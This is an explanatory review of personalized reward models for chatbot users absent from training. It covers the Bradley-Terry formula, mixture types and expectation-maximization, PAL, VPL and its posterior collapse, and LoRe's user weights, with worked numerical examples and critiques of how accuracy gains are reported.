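# How much personalized reward models improve on one shared model for unseen users

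## What is a personalized reward model, and who counts as an unseen user?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number as a score. Its developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then use the scores to train a chatbot, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or to pick the best of several responses the chatbot has written. Most reward models give a response the same score no matter who the user is. A personalized reward model also takes in information about the user, so the same response can score high for one person and low for another.

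### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth and gets two responses. One says in three lines to blot the stain and use salt and cold water. The other takes a page to explain why the stain binds to cotton and then offers four methods. The user picks the short one. That choice is one item of pairwise preference data, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, with no grade or reason. The user may like brevity, or may have picked it because they already had salt. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of recovering the reason "preference attribution", and it is worst when a person has made only a few choices.

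To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the short response scores 2 and the long one 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

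Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to fit recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the short response a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 when the user picks that response and 1.31 when the user picks the long one. In the second case, training shifts the scores towards the long response. Over thousands of choices, the model learns patterns in wording, length and content that let it score responses nobody has compared.

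A reward model's prediction of which response a person will prefer depends only on the difference between the two scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. For both pairs, the model predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A single score therefore doesn't measure how much anybody likes a response.

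### What a shared model learns when people disagree

A shared model is trained on everyone's choices without information about who made them. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern, its predicted probability for each pair in the training data equals the share of people who made that choice. If 70 of 100 people choose the short answer about the tablecloth, the model predicts 70%, a score difference of about 0.85, and ranks the short answer first for all 100. Li and colleagues call this majority voting. They think it may be reasonable where people want the same thing, as with factuality and safety, and undesirable for matters such as style.

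In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a case where 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that always gives the majority's answer fails 49% of users every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its share of the vote fails every user about half the time. A system that knows which user is asking could, in principle, satisfy them all.

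Their argument can be stated in terms of q, the probability that a given user prefers the first response. If a system must choose before it knows the user, its accuracy is at most max(E[q], 1 − E[q]), where E is the average over users. If it can choose after it knows the user, the limit is E[max(q, 1 − q)], which is never lower. When 51 people firmly prefer one response and 49 firmly prefer the other, the two limits are 51% and 100%. But if all 100 people waver, each picking the first response 51% of the time, both limits are 51% and knowing the user doesn't help. Both groups could produce the same vote count, so a split vote alone does not show that personalization would help.

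### Adding the user

A personalized reward model replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u is information about the user. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, using the personalized scores. For the user with the stained tablecloth, the short and long responses might score 2 and 1. For a chemistry teacher, they might score 0.5 and 2.5, which gives the long response an 88% probability of being preferred.

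The information in u can be a record of past choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) places a user's earlier choices in the model's input, before the new prompt. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so N choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Ten choices could distinguish 1,024 kinds if every choice were informative and noise-free.

The information can also come from a written profile containing the user's age and country, a statement of what they want from a chatbot, or a summary of what they have written before. Adding more text doesn't always help, though. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that giving ordinary reward models extracts from users' histories made them less accurate, because those models had been trained only on prompts and responses. Accuracy recovered when a separate model first used the history to list what the user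 would want from that particular answer.

The simplest option is an ID, a number that links all of one person's choices in the training data. The model learns some parameters for each ID and looks them up when that person returns. Barreto and colleagues need only this ID for training, and it need not reveal who the person is. An ID doesn't help with a new user, though, because the model hasn't learned any parameters for it. A new user must supply choices or a profile, which the model may use to pick a preference type, compute a user vector or fit a set of user weights.

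### Four test conditions

Published accuracy figures for personalized models come from quite different tests.

| Test condition | User's choices in the training data? | Choices supplied afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New pairs from seen users | Yes | None needed |
| Unseen users with adaptation examples | No | A few |
| Unseen users without adaptation examples | No | None |
| Users from another population | No, and the training users came from a different source | A few or none |

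Success with seen users shows that a model can apply a known person's tastes to new prompts. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation and distinguish it from inter-user generalisation, which covers people outside the training data. They point out that variational preference learning (VPL), a well-known method that computes a user vector from past choices, is designed to allow for new users, but its developers had tested it only on seen ones.

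In most of this literature, an unseen user is someone who is absent from training but provides a few examples for adapting the model at test time. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) define the term this way in *One Adapts to Any*. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations with people from 75 countries. They randomly split 1,286 participants into 643 seen and 643 unseen users, trained the shared part of the model on the seen users' choices, and then froze it. For each unseen user, they fitted a few weights to half of that person's conversations, 3.87 examples on average, and measured accuracy on the other half. The number of examples required from a new user can vary widely, since each unseen user in their test on summaries of Reddit posts supplied 50.

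When users are split at random, the unseen users closely resemble the seen ones because both groups come from the same website and period and received the same instructions. Testing on a different population removes this similarity. Ma and colleagues trained personalized models on users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and tested them on people from a separate question-answering dataset. The response pairs also differed, because a language model wrote one test response to meet each person's criteria and another to miss them. Singh and colleagues made a larger change, training on synthetic users and testing on real people.

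Averaging results for seen and unseen users can hide differences between the two groups. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports accuracy for each group and the mean of the two as an "overall" figure. Bose and colleagues also report overall accuracy. In their PRISM results, PAL, a method that describes each user as a blend of prototypes, has an overall accuracy of 64.9%, against 62.5% for the shared model. All of that advantage comes from seen users, for whom PAL reaches 70.8%. For unseen users its accuracy is 59.0%, two points below the shared model. In their main PRISM comparison, Li and colleagues pooled 10 seen and 10 unseen users into a single win rate, so there is no separate figure for unseen users.

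### Users who have supplied nothing

For unseen users with no choices, no profile and no known ID, u is empty, so the model must give all of them the same scores. If a share q of the population prefers the short response and the model predicts a probability p, the average training penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. The best prediction is therefore the population average, which a shared model already aims at, so the gain from personalization for these users is zero at best.

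Li and colleagues build in the fallback by giving every unknown user the ID 0 and a generic embedding, a set of numbers that represents what the training users have in common. They train this embedding by running each choice through the model twice, once with the user's real ID and once with the ID set to 0. They tested the system on ten annotators of Reddit summaries, whose preferences they overwrote so that seven always favoured the longer summary and three the shorter. For an unknown user, the model wrote summaries about as long as those of an ordinary non-personalized model. For the three annotators who favoured shorter summaries, it wrote nothing at all.

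Not every design has this safeguard. Cai and colleagues start each newcomer from a common set of user weights and adjust them with the newcomer's choices. They tune the starting weights for accuracy after the adjustment, so before any adjustment the weights may well predict worse than a plain shared model. The average is also taken over the people who supplied the training data, and Barreto and colleagues note that it is a good guide only if those people resemble the intended users. A newcomer who writes a two-sentence profile of their tastes provides some information about themselves even before making any choices.

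### Accuracy and gain

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the user chose. Random guessing yields 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so scoring the chosen response 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 5 higher.

Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers average it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right for one user and 5 of 10 for another. Pooling the pairs gives 77%, while averaging the two users' accuracies gives 65%. In their Chatbot Arena results, Xu and colleagues report pooled accuracy for VPL and PAL but averages over users for the other methods.

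The gain is the personalized model's accuracy minus the shared model's, in percentage points, on the same users and pairs. For unseen PRISM users, Bose and colleagues report 71.0% for their personalized model and 61.0% for the shared one, a gain of 10 points. The same result is also a 16% relative improvement in accuracy (10/61) and a 26% reduction in errors (from 39 per hundred pairs to 29), but "gain" here means only the difference in percentage points.

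Authors do not always distinguish percentage points from relative improvement. Ryan and colleagues write that their method improves accuracy by 4.4% on Chatbot Arena, but accuracy rose from 57.57% to 61.97%, which is 4.4 percentage points, or a relative improvement of 7.6%. The baseline was a language model that already had notes about the user, so the gain is over another personalized system rather than a shared one.

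### The fair comparison

The size of the gain depends on which shared model is the baseline. Bose and colleagues also tested an off-the-shelf reward model on the unseen PRISM users, and it reached 57.3%. Their personalized model is 13.7 points better, but training a shared model on PRISM choices, with no personalization, provides 3.7 of those points, because the model learns what PRISM participants in general like and what kinds of prompts they write. The fair baseline is therefore a shared model trained on the same choices, on top of the same underlying network. Bose and colleagues' comparison between their personalized and trained shared models meets this standard, because both are thin layers over the same frozen network.

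Unequal training data can also bias a comparison against personalization. On Chatbot Arena, using an 8-billion-parameter language model, Ryan and colleagues found 56.7% for PAL and 68.3% for a fine-tuned shared model. The shared model was trained on the full dataset of about 23,000 entries, while the filtered set for the personalized methods had 1,338 pairs in total. We can't tell from these figures how much of the 11.6-point gap comes from PAL's design and how much from its smaller training set.

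Running the methods on different networks can also distort the comparison. Xu and colleagues ran VPL on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, while their shared model used features from a much newer and larger network. For unseen users in the Reddit summary test, with 100 training examples per seen user, VPL scored 7.4 points below the shared model. Bose and colleagues ran both methods on the same network for the same task, and VPL scored 2.1 points above the shared model. With 150 examples per seen user, it scored 1.6 points below, so VPL had no consistent advantage, but the large deficit was gone. The network is the most obvious explanation, though the two experiments differ in other details too. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids the problem by running every method, including the shared baseline, on the same two small language models.

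Barreto and colleagues add a stricter control by retuning the final layer of their trained shared model on the same ten examples from each newcomer that their personalized model used. This tests whether some of the personalized model's gain comes from those examples alone, since a shared model normally doesn't see them. With simulated users, the retuned model did no better than the original shared model. Their personalized model, which started from the same network but had trained with rater IDs, predicted about 70% of the newcomers' choices correctly.

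## How does a model place a new user in a preference type?

One way to use a new user's choices is to sort the training users into a few preference types, then find which type the new user's choices fit. A mixture model learns each type's reward function and share of the population from the training users' choices alone, so nobody has to label the types. It places a new user with the same calculation it used for the training users.

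### The likelihood of one user's choices

Suppose there are K types. Type k makes up a share ηₖ of the population and has its own reward function rₖ. If we knew a user's type, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the probability pₖ of each choice, and multiplying these would give the probability of the user's whole record. Since we don't know the type, we average over the types, weighting each by its share:

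L = Σₖ ηₖ Πⱼ pₖ(choice j)

The product over choices is inside the sum over types because a single type has to account for all of a user's choices. The model therefore learns from how one person's choices are correlated. If two equally common types pick the concise answer 70% and 30% of the time, half of all choices are concise, as they would be if everybody picked at random. But two choices by the same person match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), against 50% for random picking. With two choices per person, about 160 people are enough for that gap to reach two standard errors. If the types pick the concise answer 55% and 45% of the time, the match rate is 50.5%, and reaching two standard errors takes about 40,000 people.

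Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one two-way choice per person can't reveal the preference types, however many people take part. In their counterexample, half the population has the opposite tastes to the other half, so every pair splits 50:50 whatever those tastes are.

A choice among three options can distinguish a divided population from people picking at random. If the options are a short, a medium and a long answer, a population divided between brevity and length rarely picks the medium one, while people picking at random choose it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometrics theorem to show that one such choice per person is enough, provided that rewards are linear in known features and the options vary sufficiently. They also simulated users with three personalities,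 two of them exact opposites, and gave each user a single choice. For the two opposites, the accuracy of the best-fitting learned models rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with two options to 58.4% for both with three. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so the third option closed only part of the gap.

### Expectation-maximization

Fitting a mixture involves a circular problem. To learn a type's reward function we need to know who belongs to it, and to know who belongs to it we need the reward function. Expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm from 1977, gets round this by alternating between the two:

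1. Start with K different reward functions and equal shares.
2. In the expectation step, compute for each user the probability of belonging to each type, γₖ = ηₖ Πⱼ pₖ(choice j) / L.
3. In the maximization step, set each share ηₖ to the average of γₖ over all users, and refit each rₖ to everybody's choices, counting each user's choices with weight γₖ.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the assignments settle.

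A user with a 0.93 probability of belonging to the first type and a 0.07 probability of belonging to the second contributes mostly to the first type's reward function and a little to the second's. Chidambaram and colleagues use this soft assignment, but they train K language models directly on the choices instead of training K reward models. They use each language model's probabilities, relative to the original model's, as the scores.

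*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) uses hard assignment, placing each user entirely in the type under which their choices are most probable. The rule leaves out the shares ηₖ, so it gives a type with 1% of the population the same weight as one with 99%. The paper tests the algorithm on 60 training users simulated by GPT-4, half from each of two groups with different instructions about what to prefer. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had sorted every user correctly, and the trained reward models could then place the test users.

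This was an easy case because the algorithm was given the right number of types, the groups were equal in size, and each simulated user followed one fixed instruction. The same paper also shows that a shared model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. With ten majority users for every minority user, a single reward model reached 71.6% accuracy for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

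### Placing one new user

To place a new user, the model keeps the reward functions and shares fixed and runs only the expectation step. In the earlier example, two equally common types pick the concise answer 70% and 30% of the time. If a new user picks it three times in a row, the probability of that record is 0.7³ = 0.343 for the first type and 0.3³ = 0.027 for the second. The user therefore belongs to the first type with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93. The model then predicts a 67% chance (0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3) that the fourth choice is also concise, while a shared model would still predict 50%.

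If the types pick the concise answer 55% and 45% of the time, the same three choices give a probability of only 0.65 for the first type, and the predicted chance of a fourth concise choice is 51%. It would take 13 concise choices in a row for the first type's probability to reach 0.93. Even certainty about the type would only raise the prediction to 55%.

A user's three choices will also often not all match their type. In the 70/30 case, about 22% of users will choose against their type at least two of the three times, and the model will favor the wrong type for them. Averaged over all users, the model predicts the fourth choice correctly 61% of the time, a gain of 11 points over the shared model. In the 55/45 case, the gain is less than one point.

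One of Chidambaram and colleagues' simulations resembles the weaker case. They generated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. Averaged over the four countries, a single model was 73.0% accurate, and using the types found by expectation-maximization raised this to 73.5%. Training on the true country labels gave 74.0%, so even perfect sorting improved accuracy by only one percentage point over the single model.

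The probability also depends on how common each type is. If only one person in ten belongs to the 70% type, three concise choices put a new user there with probability 0.59, compared with 0.93 if the types are equally common. A model that ignores these shares and assigns each user to a single type would still put this user in the rarer type and predict a 70% chance that the next choice is concise. The full calculation gives 53%.

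### Weights that depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) predicts each choice separately, without grouping choices by user, and lets the shares vary with the prompt. The predicted probability of a choice is Σₖ wₖ(x) pₖ(choice), where pₖ is the probability under reward function k and a small network called a router computes the shares wₖ(x) from the prompt x. A request for a joke may draw mostly on one reward function and a physics question on another. The reward functions are thin layers, or heads, on top of one frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters.

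A prompt alone often doesn't show what the person wants, so a second stage trains the router on text that also states a criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. The training uses 50 labelled choices per criterion. For each choice, the algorithm multiplies each head's weight by e^(−loss/τ), then rescales the weights to sum to one. The loss is the head's penalty on that choice, and τ sets how strongly the weights react. With τ = 1, this update is the expectation step applied to a single choice. The router learns to produce the updated weights from the text, so a new user can get suitable weights by saying what they want, without making any choices.

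These experiments use rating criteria in place of human users. On a test set with nine criteria, MiCRo reached 82.2% accuracy and a single reward head reached 65.9%. Part of that gain probably comes from how Shen and colleagues built the training data. They pooled labels from different criteria and removed the pairs on which all the criteria agreed, which left the single head with mostly contradictory examples. When they trained both models on a much larger general collection of preferences, the single head reached 80.0% on the same test and MiCRo scored one percentage point higher.

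### PAL and blended prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a blend of K prototypes, with non-negative weights wₖ that sum to one. A user with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has tastes halfway between the two prototypes, and further choices may confirm this. In an ordinary mixture model, 0.5 and 0.5 would instead be probabilities, meaning that the user belongs to one of two types and we don't know which.

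PAL comes in two forms. In the distance form, PAL-A, each prototype is a point pₖ, and the user's ideal point is the weighted average a = Σₖ wₖpₖ. A network f maps the ideal point and every prompt-response pair into a common space, and the model predicts that the user will prefer the response with the smaller squared distance ‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖². Suppose length were the only dimension and the prototypes were at 50 and 250 words. A user with equal weights would have an ideal length of 150 words and would prefer a 150-word answer to a 50-word one. A mixture model that gave the two types equal probability would predict a roughly even chance of the user preferring either answer.

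The ideal point in PAL-A is the same for every prompt. In the prompt-dependent form, PAL-B, each prototype is a function gₖ that turns the prompt into a direction, and the score measures how well the response lines up with the user's blended direction:

r(x, y, u) = ⟨f(y), Σₖ wₖgₖ(x)⟩ = Σₖ wₖ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩

PAL-B computes a weighted sum of K scores, with the prototypes as basis reward functions and the wₖ as user weights. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A took more engineering effort to get working well.

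For a new user, the network and the prototypes stay frozen and only the weights change. With two prototypes, this requires fitting only one number. A user who has supplied no choices can start from the average weights of the seen users.

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the error for new users, for a simplified PAL-A with a linear map. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

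where D is the number of dimensions of the representation, N the number of seen users and m the number of choices per user. The first term is the cost of learning the shared parts, and it shrinks as more people join the training data. The second is the cost of locating one newcomer. It depends on the number of prototypes and not on the much larger D, but halving it takes four times as many choices.

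In the main test of unseen users, PAL-B with two prototypes reached 91.6% accuracy after ten choices from each new user, close to its 92.8% for seen users. A smaller version, which trained only two thin layers on a frozen network, reached 74.7%. A non-personalized model reached 55.4%. The personalized method of Li and colleagues did about the same, at 55.3%, as expected, since it treats all unknown users alike.

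However, the 91.6% comes from Li and colleagues' relabelled Reddit summaries, in which length determined every choice and the two types disagreed on every pair, so a single noise-free answer would identify a user's type. The figure is therefore not evidence about real tastes. On PRISM, which has real users, Bose and colleagues found PAL slightly less accurate than a shared model for new users.

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on people's real choices between generated images, though only for seen users. It reached 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for the best earlier model. But they report that PAL beat the earlier model even with one prototype, which allows no personalization, so the improvement can't be attributed to the blending. They note that the people in this dataset had followed common instructions for judging the images. When different people judged the same training pair, they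 agreed 94% of the time.

### Borrowing judgements from similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses types to find people whose preferences can stand in for a new user's. Its reward model is generative, meaning that it writes an analysis before it gives a score. From the prompt and three of the user's past choices, the model writes a short description of the user and a list of weighted criteria, then scores each response against them.

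The preference groups are formed before any new user arrives. An embedding model converts each written description into a list of numbers, and K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the descriptions into 50 groups. The centre of each group becomes a prototype. Training then adjusts each prototype so that, combined with the prompt and the most relevant items from a user's history, it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as ordinary reward models, plus two penalties that keep each prototype near the centre of its group and stop it from moving too far in one update. Each description is then assigned to the nearest updated prototype.

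When a new user asks something, the model does the following:

1. It writes several analyses of the newcomer and scores the responses with each.
2. It finds the nearest prototype and picks the most similar users in that group.
3. It scores the same responses again using each similar user's history and preferences.
4. It adds the average of the newcomer's own scores to the average of the borrowed ones.

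The two averages have equal weight, regardless of how many scores are in each. The best setting used 16 of the user's own scores and 8 borrowed ones, so each borrowed score had twice the influence of one of the user's own.

Scores borrowed from similar users are a poor substitute for the user's own. On Chatbot Arena data, scores from eight similar users alone gave 66.9% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for a single analysis of the user's own choices. Combining 16 of the user's own scores with 8 borrowed ones gave 75.9%, while using 32 of the user's own and none borrowed gave 75.6%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the main benefit of borrowing in this test was less computation. Raising the number of borrowed scores from 8 to 16 cut accuracy to 72.6%.

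### Where types break down

Types can fail to separate. Two reward functions that start out identical will stay identical, apart from random noise in training, because the expectation step gives them the same weight for every user and the maximization step refits them to the same data. Chidambaram and colleagues start from K copies of one language model, so they avoid this problem by taking the first assignments from K-means clustering. Types that start apart can still merge if their members' choices are too similar, as the 55/45 example suggests. In MiCRo, one head was sometimes the best for several criteria. Shen and colleagues suggest that the criteria themselves overlap, and a head that covers two related criteria isn't necessarily a fault.

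Under hard assignment, a type can also lose all its users. It then has no data to learn from and may never regain any users. Shen and colleagues add a penalty to prevent one head from dominating, which is smallest when the router weights the heads equally. But this penalty pushes the router towards equal weights even when one type is much more common than the rest.

The result also depends on where the algorithm starts. An exact round of expectation-maximization never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can settle on a solution far from the best. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, which takes a lot of computation when each type is a separate language model. Chidambaram and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting point among their method's limitations and propose starting from users' demographics or from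 a language model's guesses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) criticizes their algorithm for being complex and lacking guarantees, and adds that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

Some people fit no type, but the type probabilities don't show this because they always sum to one. Suppose a person picks the concise answer 55% of the time, and the only available types pick it 70% and 30% of the time. After 100 choices, 55 of them concise, the model assigns the first type a probability above 99.9% and predicts a 70% chance that the next choice will be concise. More data has increased the probability of a type that describes the person wrongly. PAL can represent this person as a blend of prototypes, but it can't represent preferences outside their range. If the prototypes have ideal lengths of 50 and 250 words, PAL assigns an ideal of 250 to a user who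 wants 400. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding or updating prototypes as new users arrive.

Finally, a person's type may change with the subject. Someone might want concise answers about cooking and detailed ones about programming. In the 70/30 example, three concise choices about cooking and three detailed ones about programming cancel out, and the model predicts a 50% chance that the person will prefer the concise answer in either subject. Separate calculations for each subject would give the preferred style 67%. A type's reward function can depend on the prompt, so one type could consist of people with this combination of tastes. But two possible tastes in each of ten subjects make 1,024 combinations, far more than a mixture with a few types can represent. MiCRo's weights change with the prompt, but its router doesn't use a person's past choices.

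The subject of a prompt can also be a clue to the user's type. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are unrelated to users' types, which is reasonable when researchers assign prompts at random. But users ordinarily write their own prompts. If programmers tend to favour detailed answers, a question about code is some evidence that the person asking does too, and the expectation step does not use that evidence.

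P-GenRM writes a new description of the user for each prompt, so the same person can fall into different groups on different subjects. Zhang and colleagues show two descriptions of one PRISM user, the first for a music recommendation request and the second for a question about moral responsibility. The second adds a criterion for philosophical engagement, worth 15 points out of 100. Helpfulness is worth 30 points in both, and factual accuracy rises only from 20 to 25. The model inferred these weights, so they don't show how much the person's own preferences changed.

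## How does a model build an individual profile from a few choices?

Someone who fits none of the preference types needs a profile of their own. Training a separate reward model for each person isn't realistic, because it usually takes thousands of choices and a new user may supply only five or ten. Individual methods therefore learn nearly all of the model from the training users and set only a small part from the new user's choices. Depending on the method, that part is a user vector computed by a network, a few user weights, or a written description.

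### Encoding choices as a user vector

Variational preference learning (VPL) has an encoder, which turns a user's choices into a user vector, and a decoder, which scores responses with the help of that vector. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train the two networks together. For a new user both stay fixed, and VPL does the following:

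1. A language model converts the prompt and chosen response of each past choice into an embedding, and does the same for the prompt and rejected response.
2. A small network merges the two embeddings of each choice into one.
3. An attention layer combines the results for all the choices and outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the user vector z.
4. The decoder takes a value of z drawn from this distribution, along with the embedding of a new response, and returns a score.

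The encoder outputs a distribution because a few choices are compatible with many tastes. Ideally, training would average the probability of a user's choices over every possible z, but that integral is too hard to compute. VPL instead maximizes a substitute, which for β = 1 is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average:

E over users [ E over z ~ q(z | D) [ log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x, z) ] − β · KL( q(z | D) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

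Here D is the user's choices and q is the encoder's distribution. The first term is high when the vectors drawn from q make the user's choices probable. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and N(0, I) is a default in which every number in z has mean 0 and variance 1. A number with mean μ and variance σ² adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the divergence, which is zero at the default and 0.82 for a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The factor β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each training user an isolated spot, leaving the decoder untrained on the places in between, where new users may fall.

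Poddar and colleagues use each training pair four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same user's past choices, so that the encoder learns to infer the same tastes from different choices. In their larger language tests, they drew these selections from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons, or 16 with a bigger network. They compare this to a survey in which each user answers two to eight of the questions. It is harder to profile a new user from a chat history full of prompts that nobody else has written.

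VPL's scores can have very different scales for different user vectors, because choices only reveal differences between scores. This causes problems when one language model learns from many users' scores. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each raw score with the average probability that the response would be preferred to others in a sample, which is always between 0 and 1.

A more basic weakness is that the encoder is fixed after training, so if it infers the wrong preferences from a newcomer's first choices, further choices may not help much. Bose and colleagues found that adding adaptation examples hardly changed VPL's user vectors. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that VPL performed the same with 20 answers from each simulated user as with 10.

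Group preference optimization (GPO), a method from 2023, doesn't use this kind of user vector. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the choice in a new pair from the embeddings of that pair and of earlier choices. Its original task was to predict a group's answers to multiple-choice questions from a few of the group's other answers. Cai and colleagues and Ryan and colleagues have since tested it on individual chatbot users. GPO doesn't compute a lasting profile of a new user, but takes the user's earlier choices as part of its input. In principle, this lets it rely mainly on earlier choices about cooking when the new question is about cooking. But all of the personalization has to come from the input, so two people whose first choices look alike will get nearly the same predictions. Cai and colleagues argue that a few choices often aren't enough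 to tell one user from another.

### When the user vector carries no information

An encoder can also fail completely. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL sometimes gives every user almost the same distribution, with means near 0 and variances near 1. This failure, called posterior collapse, reduces the penalty to zero. The decoder learns to ignore z, so VPL becomes a shared model.

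Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the decoder learns to do without z. First, people's choices are noisy and the texts are complex, so z is unreliable early in training. Second, the decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices fairly well.

They tested this on simulated users who each cared about one of four things: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. Across three values of β and two network sizes, no number in VPL's user vector varied noticeably between users, and VPL's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of a shared model's. Lowering β did not reliably help. With only two kinds of user, the lowest value again produced no noticeable variation in any of the numbers, while at a value ten times higher about 90% of them varied.

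To find out what a working encoder does differently, Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices, so that every chosen response became the rejected one. When VPL was working, the means changed sign and the variances stayed the same. When it had collapsed, neither changed. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave like the working one by adding this penalty:

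½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

The vectors μ and ℓ contain the means and the logarithms of the variances, μ′ and ℓ′ are their counterparts for the reversed choices, and η sets the balance between the two parts. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The penalty is therefore zero when μ and μ′ point in exactly opposite directions and ℓ and ℓ′ point in the same direction.

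SPL also passes z through a series of shifts and stretches, which can turn the encoder's bell curve into a more complicated shape. An extra encoder output, c, controls these steps, and c′ is the same output for the reversed choices. The term ½(c − c′) sets the shifts and changes sign when the choices are reversed, while ½(c + c′) sets the stretches and stays the same. The decoder also learns to rely more on z when z carries a stronger signal about the user.

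With four kinds of simulated user, SPL kept 77% to 96% of the numbers in the user vector active and was about five points more accurate than VPL. But active numbers don't always make predictions much more accurate. In the two-type test, about 90% of VPL's numbers were active, yet VPL was within 0.2 points of the shared model, and SPL was only about one point better. The numbers may vary because users answered different questions rather than because they have different tastes. Collapse isn't inevitable on these data, since Poddar and colleagues' plots, made with the older GPT-2, show the same two kinds of user in separate clusters.

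### Weighting shared reward functions

Instead of computing a user vector with an encoder, a model can describe each user by how much a few shared scoring functions count for them:

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

The φs are basis reward functions learned from the training users, and the ws are a user's weights on those functions. For a new user, the basis functions stay fixed and only the weights are fitted. Each choice reduces to K numbers, the differences in score between the chosen and rejected responses on each function. The weighted sum of these differences goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, so finding the weights is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Any minimum the fitting procedure reaches has the lowest possible loss.

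Suppose there are two basis functions, one that scores brevity and one that scores warmth. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so if brevity has weight w, warmth has weight 1 − w. A new user makes three choices:

| Choice | Brevity, chosen minus rejected | Warmth, chosen minus rejected | Weighted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | 3w − 2 |
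| 3 | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3w |

The user took the shorter, cooler response twice and the longer, warmer one once. The total penalty is 1.92 at w = 0.5, 1.65 at w = 0.8 and 1.75 at w = 1. The minimum is at 0.8, so this user's weights are 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth. For a new pair in which one response is a point ahead on brevity and a point behind on warmth, the weighted difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the model predicts a 65% chance that the user will prefer the shorter response. Equal weights would have given 50%.

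Without the third choice, the penalty would keep falling until w reached 1, and the model would give warmth no weight for this user on the basis of two choices. If the weights could take any value, they would grow without limit, because doubling a set of weights that gets every choice right always lowers the penalty. With so few choices per person, the fitting needs some constraint.

As in the example, the weights in LoRe, Bose and colleagues' method, can't be negative and must sum to one. Someone who dislikes warmth would need a negative weight on it, so LoRe can represent them only if another basis function rewards a cool tone.

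The idea behind LoRe comes from recommender systems, which fill the gaps in a table of users and items by assuming that each user's row is a blend of a few basic rows. Prompts and responses are too numerous to list in a table, so LoRe replaces the basic rows with functions that can score any text. In the experiments, each function is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in a frozen embedding. Fitting a separate weighted sum for a new user would require estimating 4,096 weights from a few choices, while LoRe estimates only one weight per function. During training, it averages the penalty within each user before adding the users together, so someone with 100 choices counts no more than someone with five.

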